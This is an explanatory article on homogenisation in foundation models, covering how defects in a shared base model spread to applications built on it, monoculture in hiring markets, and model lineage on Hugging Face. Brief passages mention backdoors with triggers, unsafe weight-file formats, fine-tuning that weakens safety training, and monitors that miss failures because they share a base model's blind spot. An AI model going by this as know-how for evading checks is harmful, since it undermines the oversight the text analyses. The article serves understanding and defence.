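# Homogenisation in foundation models: how defects in a shared base model reach the systems built on it

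## What is shared when many applications use one model

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many people then adapt to different tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, August 2021), a survey by more than a hundred researchers, introduced the term. Its examples were BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018; GPT-3, a much larger one from OpenAI; and CLIP, also from OpenAI, which matches images with captions. A bank's chatbot and a tool that summarises medical notes may look unrelated but be built on the same foundation model, which is then the base model of both.

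Homogenisation is the growing reliance of many applications on the same methods, data and models, and above all on the same base model. It matters because an improvement to a base model can benefit every application built on it, while a defect, such as a bias, a gap in knowledge or a security weakness, can reach them all too. The word is also commonly used for the loss of variety in texts and ideas that people produce with AI, which is a separate subject. Burtch (2026) discusses both in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* and describes monoculture as the state in which many actors depend on one component or algorithm, so that a single fault or bias reaches them all.

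### From raw text to a base model

Pretraining is the expensive first stage. For a language model, the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A tokeniser follows a fixed procedure to split each passage into a sequence of tokens, which are words and parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights; GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

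The developer then hides a token (the next one for GPT-3, one in the middle of a sentence for BERT), has the model assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and adjusts the weights so that the true token gets a higher probability. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, next-token training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers, and this is why the training data can be so large. It is also why pretraining picks up defects so easily. The loss falls whenever the model predicts the text better, whether or not the text is true or fair. If a stereotype helps to predict the next word on the web, storing the stereotype lowers the loss.

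Most developers of chat models add a second stage, post-training, in which they train the model further on example answers and on ratings of which answers people or other models prefer. An application developer who starts from such a model gets the results of both stages.

### Five ways to adapt it

Bommasani and colleagues explain that how a developer adapts a base model depends on the computing budget, the amount of task data, and how much access the model's owner allows.

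Prompting is the least demanding of the three methods. The developer writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the system places them before each user's input. The model's weights and tokeniser stay the same. A good prompt can steer the model away from a bad behaviour, but the model can still produce that behaviour in response to some other input.

A classifier on frozen features goes one step further. As an input $x$ passes through the base, the model computes a long list of numbers that represents it, its features $\phi(x)$. The developer keeps the base fixed and trains only a small final layer on top:

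$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(V\phi(x) + c).$$

Only $V$ and $c$ change. If the base model gives two inputs identical features, as it might for two words of a dialect that was rare in its pretraining data, the classifier cannot separate them, whatever the choice of $V$ and however much task data the developer has. But the classifier can put zero weight on a feature that carries a bias, so that the bias remains in the system without affecting its answers.

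In full fine-tuning, the developer continues training on task data and lets every weight change from its pretrained value. Usually only the architecture and the tokeniser stay exactly the same. Errors on the new data determine the updates, so behaviour that the new data never exercise is not deliberately corrected, though it may still change. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of old skills when the training data change. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as an obstacle to keeping models up to date, but it can also help a developer who wants to remove a defect.

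Developers can also fine-tune only a small set of weights, which takes less computation than full fine-tuning. In the low-rank version, the developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction to it, so that the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Other versions train only the model's bias terms, small modules between the existing layers, or a sequence of artificial input vectors that serves as a prompt. Some of these methods match full fine-tuning while updating a thousandth as many weights. Two applications made this way can run on one stored copy of the base model, each with its own small set of trained weights. They may still behave differently, because a small change in weights can make a large change in output.

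Distillation differs from the other forms of sharing because it need not copy any weights. One model, the teacher, produces outputs, and a developer trains another model, the student, on them. The student can have its own architecture, tokeniser and starting weights. It learns from the teacher's behaviour on the inputs the developer chose, and any mistake in those outputs becomes a training target. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "distillation" for cases where the student's training explicitly aims at mimicry, and note that under a looser definition almost any training on model-generated data would count.

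Real systems combine these methods. A company might fine-tune a base model, distil the result into a smaller model, and add a prompt and an output filter. Hong and colleagues count 13 ways one model or dataset can affect another, some of them indirect, such as using a model to decide which documents go into a training set.

### Where a defect can sit

Applications built on the same model can all inherit defects from its training data. In *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) explain that duplicated passages encourage a model to memorise them, which is a privacy risk, while noisy or mismatched examples weaken it on later tasks and harmful content makes it more likely to produce such content. Training data can also contain too few examples of some concepts. The builders of CLIP collected at most 20,000 image-caption pairs for each of 500,000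 visual concepts, but many concepts have far fewer, and Chen and colleagues report that chatbots and image generators that rely on CLIP do badly on those rare concepts.

Systems can also make the same mistake without sharing a base model, if they were trained on the same flawed data. Many image classifiers trained separately on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, use the same shortcuts, such as treating green grass as a sign of a cow.

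The tokeniser gets less attention. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists it with base models, training data and architectures among the components that companies reuse. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in the model's input table, so replacing the tokeniser means retraining at least that table, and developers who adapt a model mostly keep the original tokeniser. If it splits text in some language into many short fragments, that text takes more tokens and more computation to process in every downstream application.

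The applications also share the model's weights, which hold whatever it picked up in training, including associations between words, memorised passages, and possibly a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The file that stores the weights can be hazardous too. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a vulnerable model on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, that had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four of them had moved to a safer file format. The other 20 kept the original format, which can run hidden code when a program loads the file. An attacker could plausibly exploit this, though the example does not record an attack. Fine-tuning cannot fix the defect, because a developer could change every weight and still pass on the unsafe format.

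Post-training can also introduce defects, since the model comes to reflect the preferences and blind spots of the people or models that rated its answers. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that learning from other models' preferences can make a model overconfident and narrow the range of viewpoints it expresses. Post-training may also hide a defect without removing it. In a position paper, *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues (2025) compare a trained model to a baked cake, which can still be decorated although its ingredients can no longer be changed. The comparison is probably too strong as a general rule, since full fine-tuning changes every weight. Still, Chen and colleagues similarly warn that fine-tuning may only conceal the effects of bad pretraining data.

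Many applications don't hold a copy of the model but send each request to a provider's servers, as developers who used GPT-3 had to do. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this makes the provider a single point of trust for all the private data that passes through, and a natural target for anyone who wants to take many services offline at once. The provider can also replace the model while the applications are running, so a new fault or a repair can reach every customer overnight, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it.

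### The claim that every adapted model inherits the flaws

Bommasani and colleagues present homogenisation as the latest stage of a long development. From the 1990s, machine learning allowed many tasks to share a learning algorithm. Logistic regression, for example, could filter spam or predict a diagnosis, although experts still had to design the inputs for each task. From around 2010, deep learning allowed tasks to share an architecture, since one type of neural network could work from raw pixels or raw text. Each application still trained its own network, whereas applications built on a foundation model share the trained model itself.

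Bommasani and colleagues wrote that by 2021 almost all the leading language systems came from a handful of base models, so one better base could improve the whole field at once. They compare a base model to an operating system. Attackers target it because so much depends on it, but for the same reason it can justify far more spending on security than any single application could afford. They also warn that flaws in the base are "blindly inherited by all adapted models".

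Bommasani and colleagues think emergence makes this worse. Emergence is behaviour that arises from training without anybody having specified it. Their main example is GPT-3's ability to perform a new task from a description in its prompt, which its developers had neither specifically trained for nor expected. If nobody specified what a model should do, its developers have nothing to check it against and cannot give their customers a complete list of its faults. CLIP, for instance, classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition system built on CLIP might keep this sensitivity to written words, so a person could evade it by wearing printed clothing. A developer who thought of face recognition as a purely visual task would have little reason to test for that.

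This is a good argument that inherited defects will be hard to foresee, but a weaker one that defects will be inherited, because an unexpected flaw is no more likely to survive fine-tuning than an expected one. Whether a flaw survives has to be established separately.

The survey is in fact less categorical in other places. Its introduction also says that AI systems "might" inherit the same biases; the chapter on ethics ties the amplification of a base's flaws to use "with minimal adaptation", and allows that developers may remove a behaviour during adaptation. (Different groups of authors wrote the different chapters, which may explain some of the variation.) Chen and colleagues build the same dependence into their definition. They write inheritance as

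$$CI = g\big(D_{\text{down}},\, f(D_{\text{up}}, M, A_{\text{up}}),\, A_{\text{down}}\big),$$

where $f$ gives the base that results from pretraining model $M$ on data $D_{\text{up}}$ with algorithm $A_{\text{up}}$, and $g$ gives the harm after somebody adapts that base with data $D_{\text{down}}$ and algorithm $A_{\text{down}}$. The formula doesn't say what $g$ looks like, but if the downstream terms matter, the same flaw can come through one adaptation and disappear in another.

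"All" and "blindly" are empirical claims that need to be tested. "All" covers every kind of defect and every kind of adaptation, so a single flaw that fine-tuning reliably removes would refute the claim as stated. "Blindly" implies that adaptation carries over good and bad properties alike, without anyone choosing. But the good properties may not always carry over. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can weaken a model's safety training, so an application may lose a good property of its base model and keep the bad ones.

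If an adapted model shows the same bias as its base, the bias may still have come from the adaptation data. Testing this requires putting a base without the bias through the same adaptation. A failure common to many systems also doesn't prove that they share a base. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that faults in one model can spread to the applications that depend on it, but adds that models built separately may also have weaknesses in common. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) suggests several reasons for common weaknesses, including overlapping pretraining data, near-identical architectures, similar post-training recipes and distillation from the same few teacher models.

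*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), an early test by some of the researchers who had made the claim, examined whether systems that share a component fail the same people more often than their separate error rates would predict. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a base model did not always, which surprised the researchers. In their experiments with CLIP and with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, classifiers on frozen features consistently concentrated failures on the same people more than fine-tuned models did. This is roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning can change flawed features that freezing leaves intact, although the experiments measured whom the systems failed and did not trace any particular flaw from the base into the systems built on it.

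## When a shared defect is worse than many separate ones

Suppose each of a hundred applications fails on 2% of days. If the failures are independent, about two fail on an average day, and the chance that ten or more fail on a given day is about 3 in 100,000, or roughly one day in 80 years.

Now suppose all hundred run on one base model, and a defect in it makes them all fail on 1% of days. On the other days each application fails independently at a rate of 1.01%, so its overall failure rate is still 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0101 = 2%. The owner of any single application would see no difference in its record, but all hundred now fail together three or four times a year.

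On most days, the applications with the shared defect look better than the set with independent failures. They get through 36% of days without any failure, compared with 13% for the independent set. Someone who watched them for a month would have a 74% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might well conclude that they were the more reliable set.

Whether the shared defect is worse depends on what failures cost. Let $X_i$ be 1 if application $i$ fails on a given day and 0 otherwise, and let each failure cost $c$. The expected cost per day is

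$$\mathbb{E}\Big[c\sum_{i=1}^{100} X_i\Big] = c\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathbb{E}[X_i] = 100 \times 0.02 \times c = 2c,$$

with or without independence, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. If a hundred online shops each lose a day's orders whenever their software fails, the shared defect costs them exactly as much in the long run as separate defects would. Anybody who thinks that shared defects are worse therefore needs a further premise.

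Harm might grow faster than the number of failures. When one hospital's admissions software fails, ambulances can drive to the next hospital, but not if every hospital's software has failed. If harm rises with the square of the number of failures, for instance, it averages about 6 units a day with independent failures and 102 with the shared defect. A shared defect can also be preferable, as it is for a production line that needs all hundred applications and stops as soon as one of them fails. The line stops on 87% of days with independent failures but only 64% with the shared defect.

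Crowding can also make harm grow faster than the number of choices causing it, even without a defect. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which fifty shippers let language models choose among twenty carriers. On the first day, shippers using OpenAI's models sent between 34 and 38 of their fifty requests to the same carrier. Each choice may have been sensible on its own, but a carrier with a limited number of trucks cannot serve them all. Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clearly detectable effect on the crowding, while showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced it by a third. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that using a variety of models does not always prevent everyone from making the same choice.

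An attacker changes the calculation differently, because the 2% is no longer fixed. Suppose finding a flaw costs $50,000 and each break-in yields $10,000. Nobody would attack a hundred applications with separate flaws. If all hundred share the same flaw, finding it once yields $1 million.

The remaining premise is that the failures hit the same people each time.

### Measuring whether the same people lose every time

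In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues use the term outcome homogenisation for the situation in which one person or group gets the bad outcome from every decision-maker. Their measure compares how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance. For $k$ decision-makers, let $F^i = 1$ mean that decision-maker $i$ fails a given person. The ratio is

$$H = \frac{\Pr(F^1 = 1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } F^k = 1)}{\Pr(F^1 = 1) \times \dots \times \Pr(F^k = 1)}.$$

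If the same 10,000 people apply to three employers, and each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 10% of them, there are 3,000 wrongful rejections in total, however the errors overlap. The overlap determines how many people are rejected everywhere. If the errors were independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of applicants, or 10 people, would be wrongly rejected by all three employers. If the actual figure is 2%, or 200 people, that is 20 times as many as independent errors would produce.

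A ratio of 1 means that joint failures are as common as chance predicts. In this example the ratio can reach at most 100, when all three employers reject the same thousand people. Bommasani and colleagues divide by the chance rate because otherwise inaccurate systems would always look worse, and a few people whom every system fails could go unnoticed when the systems are accurate overall. But the ratio alone doesn't show how many people every system fails. If each screener wrongly rejected only 1% of applicants, a ratio of 20 would mean that all three wrongly rejected one applicant in 50,000.

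There is also a version for groups, which puts each group's failure rates in place of the individual's. Suppose that half the applicants belong to a group that each employer wrongly rejects 5% of the time, and the other half to a group with a rate of 15%. The average is still 10%, and the group ratio is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.05^3 + 0.15^3)}{0.1^3} = 1.75.$$

So even a threefold disparity between groups produces a ratio much smaller than 20. The individual-level measure can detect people whom every system fails for reasons unrelated to any group anyone checked.

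A high ratio doesn't prove that a shared component caused it. Some applications are hard for anyone to judge, and human recruiters with the same prejudices also reject the same people. But human bias is far from uniform. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions.

### Two firms and one better ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times. The usual worry about monoculture comes from farming, where a field with a single variety of crop may do very well until a disease arrives that the variety cannot resist. That analogy suggests that a shared algorithm gives everyone better decisions in normal times, but at the risk of disaster.

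In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Candidate $i$ is worth $x_i$ to either firm, with $x_1 > x_2 > \dots > x_n$, but the firms can't observe these values. Each firm either has its own staff rank the candidates or buys a ranking from a vendor. The two firms' staff make independent mistakes. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but if both firms buy its ranking, they get the same one. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest remaining candidate on its own list.

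A small case is easy to work out by hand. Let three candidates be worth 2, 1 and 0. Errors follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models of imperfect ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Let that factor be 2 for the staff and 2.2 for the algorithm. The staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Averaged over hiring first and hiring second, the expected value of a firm's hire is:

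| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own staff** | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both firms buy it, and each ends up with 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 it would have had if the algorithm had never been for sale. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

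The loss arises because two separate rankings give the best candidate two chances. The second firm's staff may choose her even if the first firm's staff overlook her. When both firms use the algorithm and it ranks her last, nobody hires her. In the example, she goes without a job 12.4% of the time if the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% if they rely on their own staff. Neither firm can avoid the loss by going back to its own staff while the other keeps the algorithm, because the other would still have the more accurate ranking and would more often take the best candidate first.

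Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this happens whenever two conditions hold. Let $\pi$ and $\sigma$ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the values of the candidates whom $\pi$ puts first and second. The first condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0.$$

A ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, even when another equally good ranking disagrees about who is best. The firm hiring second therefore does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on the list its rival just used. The other condition is that the second firm does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to remain.

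The proof starts with a firm whose rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm were exactly as accurate as the firm's staff, the firm would prefer its staff, because its decisions would be independent of its rival's and no less accurate. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. Accuracy varies continuously, so at some level in between the firm is indifferent. At that level, the firm does only as well with the algorithm as its staff would do against a rival using the algorithm. By the second condition, this is worse than its staff would do against a rival that also relied on staff. When both firms use the algorithm, both are therefore worse off than if neither had it. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off.

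The loss is usually small. Kleinberg and Raghavan find a loss of about 4% in one case with normally distributed errors and three candidates whose values come from a uniform distribution centred on zero. In their example with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. A sufficiently accurate algorithm makes both firms better off. Sharing makes no difference in the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of ranking, and with certain other patterns of error a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its rival.

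Later work has tried to determine how much harm monoculture could do. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, report a bound for a more general market in which firms choose freely among shared and private rankings. The firms' best achievable total is at most twice what they get when each acts in its own interest, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound for a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves other models open. These bounds call for some caution because a ratio between two totals has no clear meaning if one of them is negative. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that a bad hire may cost a firm more than he produces, and under that assumption they construct cases where the total value of the hires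 turns from positive to negative.

### A market with many firms

The two-firm model describes a small market in which candidates accept whatever job they are offered. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models many firms competing for many applicants who have their own preferences. It compares monoculture, where all the firms use the same imperfect estimate of each applicant's value, with polyculture, where each firm makes its own independent estimate.

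Each firm sets a cutoff and makes an offer to everybody who scores above it. Applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoffs settle at the level that exactly fills the firms' places. The outcome is a stable matching, which means that no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they got. (The firms judge by their estimates here, so they can be content with a match that is in fact a poor one.)

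Under monoculture an applicant has a single score, so she gets an offer from every firm or from none, and everybody who gets a job gets their first choice. Under polyculture each firm scores her separately, and she needs only one firm to overrate her. With many firms this leads to good hiring, because every applicant gets many chances to be overrated. An applicant's highest score out of a hundred is her true value plus a large error, and the largest of a hundred errors is about the same for everyone if extreme errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution. The firms then hire almost exactly the best applicants, although each has only a rough idea of who they are and they share no information. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if extreme errors are common, polyculture comes to resemble hiring at random.

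In this model, firms lose from monoculture, while applicants gain on average because more of them get the job they wanted most. The number who get no job is the same, since the firms have the same number of places to fill. In one of Peng and Garg's simulated markets, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs at 25 firms, and 500 get no job under either system.

Some applicants are worse off under monoculture, even though applicants gain on average. A strong applicant is almost certain of a job under polyculture, but under monoculture a bad score could leave them without one. For some applicants, monoculture offers a better chance of their favourite job and polyculture a better chance of any job, so which they should prefer depends on how they feel about risk. People who can afford to send many applications also lose part of their advantage under monoculture, because applying to another firm with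 the same information does them little good. Peng and Garg count this in monoculture's favour, because American students who applied to 15 or more colleges were two and a half times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

Peng and Garg acknowledge that their result doesn't address the concern that monoculture could make racial or socioeconomic bias worse and more widespread. This is a serious limitation when applying the result to a defect in a base model. The errors in their model are random and favour nobody in advance, so sharing them changes which people lose but doesn't single out any kind of person.

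### Exclusion, and the case against worrying about it

Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask whether an employer wrongs a good applicant by rejecting her for a bad reason. Usually not, they argue, if it is only one employer. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces damages her own business, but she has no duty to applicants to run it efficiently. (Rejecting someone because of race is wrong, as is breaking a promise about the criteria, but neither is wrong because it is arbitrary.)

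They think this changes when much of an industry uses the same algorithm to make decisions. They imagine training data with only a few graduates of Williams College, all of whom happened to be terrible employees. An algorithm trained on this data might mark down every Williams graduate. The graduates lose one possible employer if a single firm uses it, but are shut out of the whole industry if every firm does. The algorithm could still pass standard fairness tests, which compare groups such as races and sexes and do not identify people whom every employer misjudges.

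Creel and Hellman hold that shutting a person out of every job or loan needs a justification even when the algorithm is accurate, because that person suffers a much greater harm than someone whom one firm turned down. If the algorithm is arbitrary, there is no justification. How serious the wrong is depends on how many opportunities the person loses and how much those opportunities matter. Breaking up a dominant vendor might not be enough, since its successors could train on the same data and reject the same people, so Creel and Hellman also propose adding some randomness to the decisions.

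Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs limits how many applicants can be left without one. If a hundred people apply for ninety jobs, ten will have no job under any system. Being rejected by one employer that uses a shared ranking also doesn't mean being rejected by all of them, because the candidate ranked second loses the first job but gets the next one.

A higher outcome homogenisation ratio doesn't necessarily mean that more people are out of work. In the example with three employers, 190 more people out of 10,000 fail every screening than chance would predict. But if the employers have a fixed number of vacancies, those 190 may be out of work in place of 190 others. The ratio measures only the screening results, and what happens afterwards depends on the market.

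Hedden and Raghavan next show that if nothing is known about the algorithms, so that every ranking is equally likely, monoculture is no more likely to exclude an entire group than separate algorithms are. With three candidates and two jobs, a given candidate gets no job in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, a third in both cases. They concede that this changes if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group. A shared algorithm is then certain to shut out a whole group, whereas with separate algorithms somebody from every group may still find work. (If no algorithm has such a bias, a group can still be excluded by accident under separate algorithms, but not under a shared one.) A base model with a known prejudice is much closer to the case of extreme bias than to that of random rankings.

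Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a monoculture could in principle improve accuracy by averaging the scores of all the separate algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined ranking selected the best people, separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking was some way behind. But somebody would have to build and maintain all the separate algorithms first, which they admit may be impractical. They also think a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, since its ranking directly determines who gets hired.

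The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive is that monoculture may prevent people from discovering its mistakes. If a recruitment platform gives a good candidate a low rank, recruiters stop seeing her, and the platform gets no evidence that the rank was wrong. With several platforms, she might get a chance through another one. They prove a version of this for people who repeatedly pick whichever of two options has the better record so far. Over a long enough period, a population that pools its records is more likely to fail to identify the better option than one split into groups that keep separate records. Real platforms experiment with options they rate lower, which makes the problem less severe.

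Their reply about exclusion holds only where people compete for a limited number of places, as they do for jobs, college admissions and perhaps loans. They acknowledge that it doesn't apply to film awards, for example, where every jury could choose the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice for future work. When a diagnostic program misses a tumour, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis in exchange. If three programs each miss 10% of tumours and all three miss the same 2%, then 2% of these patients remain undiagnosed after three opinions, compared with 0.1% if the programs' errors were independent. Many uses of foundation models, such as answering questions, writing code and detecting fraud, resemble medicine more than hiring in this respect.

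### What it would take to cause a catastrophe

Poor hiring and unfair exclusion are real harms, but they are far from catastrophic. The same is true in most industries of losing a hundred applications for an hour. A shared defect could do far more damage if it stayed hidden until something triggered it in many places at once, the systems meant to catch it were built on the same base model, and repair was slow. The applications would also have to control something important.

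Applications that share a defect don't necessarily fail at the same time. If each one encounters the fatal input separately, the failures are independent again even though they have one cause, and the first failure can warn the other 99 owners. Simultaneous failure needs a common event, such as a faulty update from the provider, a particular date, a text that spreads across the web or an attacker who sends the same input everywhere. In its report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute warns of this risk in groups of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. If all the agents have the same base model, a single malicious prompt or unusual situation can make them all fail together.

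How long a defect stays hidden depends mainly on how rare its trigger is. The defect in the hundred applications strikes on 1% of days, so the chance that nobody has seen it after a year is less than 3%. If it struck on one day in 10,000, the chance would be 96%. A rarer trigger lowers the expected harm in any one year, but it also gives developers more time to build applications on the base model that will eventually fail together.

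Monitoring should help, but it may not if the monitor shares the applications' defect. Suppose a monitor built on a different base model checks the hundred applications and misses only 5% of their joint failures. An undetected joint failure then happens on 0.05% of days, or about once in five and a half years. If the monitor has the same base model and therefore the same blind spot, it may detect none of them, and undetected joint failures would again happen three or four times a year. Adding more monitors built on that base model wouldn't reduce the number.

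*Risk Analysis Techniques* illustrates this with an invented company that uses five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. Criminals find phrasing that the base consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer by three Gradient Institute staff, suggests treating unanimous agreement about an ambiguous or novel case as a possible warning sign. It also says the danger was largely theoretical when *Risk Analysis Techniques* came out in mid-2025. Using a monitor with a different base is an obvious precaution but not a guarantee, because separately built models may also share weaknesses, a concern raised in both publications and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Gradient Institute says the International AI Safety Report has cited its work on multi-agent systems.

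The harm from a defect grows with the time it takes to repair. If the hundred applications send their requests to one provider and it restores an earlier version within an hour, the total loss is a hundred application-hours. If each owner runs a downloaded copy and needs thirty days to replace it, the loss is 72,000 application-hours. Switching to another product is quicker only if that product is built on a different base model, and an owner who has no record of which base model an application uses may not realise that it needs repair.

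## How much reuse there is and how visible it is

Hugging Face is the easiest place to count how many models share a base, because developers who upload an adapted model there can tag it with the model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these tags for the 1.86 million models then on the platform. The tags link adapted models to their parents, forming family trees that each have a base model at the root.

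IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen come directly from it: five fine-tuned models and thirteen quantised copies, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

### Family trees

Some chains of adaptation run to nearly 40 generations, but most are short. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. In 40,922 cases the model also had a recorded grandparent, and in 10,965 a great-grandparent. So about four out of five fine-tuned models are one recorded step from their base model, and only one recorded round of fine-tuning could have removed a defect in the base.

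Fine-tuned models are also spread across more parents than one might expect. Of the 18.3 billion possible pairs of fine-tuned models, about 120 million have the same parent. That is 0.66%, the rate we would see if the models were divided evenly among about 150 parents. Together with the number of sets of three models that have the same parent, this implies that the most popular parent had between 4,800 and 10,500 fine-tuned children, or at most 5.5% of all fine-tuned models.

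These figures understate how much the models have in common. They leave out cousins, and Laufer and colleagues treat each size of a model as a separate base. So two sizes of Alibaba's language model Qwen1.5 count as unrelated, although they may well share weaknesses from similar training.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, repeated the exercise with the 2.56 million models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026. Their cleaned network contains 685,139 models, of which 61,386 are bases, so there are about ten adapted models for each base. They sorted the adapted models by method:

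| Method | What happens to the parent's weights | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Stay frozen, with a small trained addition | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuning | Change during further training | 243,502 |
| Quantisation | Lose some numerical precision | 124,908 |
| Merging | Combine with the weights of other models | 14,455 |

About 60% of the adapted models are adapters or quantised copies. Both keep the parent's weights unchanged apart from rounding, so a defect in those weights has a good chance of surviving, although an adapter may mask it.

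One connected group contains 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the network, but these models do not all share a common ancestor. The group includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which different organisations trained separately. When somebody merges two models from different families, the merged model connects the two families, although a fault in the first base cannot reach the second base's other descendants. The group has about 24,500 more links than it would if every model had at most one parent, so it contains many such connections.

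How unevenly developers choose parent models is a better sign of concentration. Wei and colleagues found that, among models with at least five direct descendants, the number of direct descendants roughly follows a power law with exponent 1.92. Under that law, about 12% of these models would have at least 50 and 1.4% would have at least 500. A defect in a randomly chosen model would usually affect few others, but one in a popular base could affect thousands.

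Developers also tend to go back to the original. Only 29,286 adapted models in the network have recorded descendants of their own. For each of these, Wei and colleagues looked at the models released in the following 90 days and calculated

$$MDI = \frac{X - Z}{X + Y + Z},$$

where $X$ is the number built on the adapted model but not on its parent, $Z$ the number built on the parent but not on the adapted model, and $Y$ the number built on both. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The index runs from −1 to 1, and its average was −0.53. This partly reflects the popularity of the parents, since a parent with hundreds of other children pushes the index towards −1 however well the adapted model does. Still, if a developer repairs a flaw in an adapted copy, most later developers will start from the unrepaired original.

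### Missing and mistaken parents

Wei and colleagues looked for the name of each model's parent in its tags, falling back on adapter settings and documentation. They obtained usable records for 750,495 models, or 29% of those on Hugging Face. Some of the other 71% are bases that nobody adapted, and others are adapted models whose developers recorded nothing. Metadata alone can't separate the two, so nobody knows what proportion of the models on Hugging Face are adaptations.

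Documentation fills only part of the gap. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of all models had no model card, the page where a developer describes a model. Cards are much more common for models in family trees, but a child's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. Roughly 30% of adapted models have a card with wording that marks it as automatically generated.

*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tests how much a reader could learn from the cards. It covers 2,055 links between an adapted model and a known base. The study removed the structured part of each card, where developers can record the base, and used a simple program to extract every model name from the remaining text. The extracted names included the correct base in 54.3% of cases. In the other cases, someone who had only that text would have had to find the base another way, perhaps through technical tests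 on the weights.

Some parent records are useless or wrong. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes parents recorded under a generic name or as a folder on the developer's own computer, and models listed as their own parent. A merged model may have several real parents, but the analysis keeps only the most downloaded one, to avoid counting the same model several times. That rule is sensible for counting lineages but would be a poor one for tracing a defect, which could just as well have come from a less popular parent.

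A change of licence can also hide a model's origin. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues found that when a Gemma model's child has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of the Gemma agreement. Across all model families, the licence differed between parent and child in about 15% of 320,065 recorded cases.

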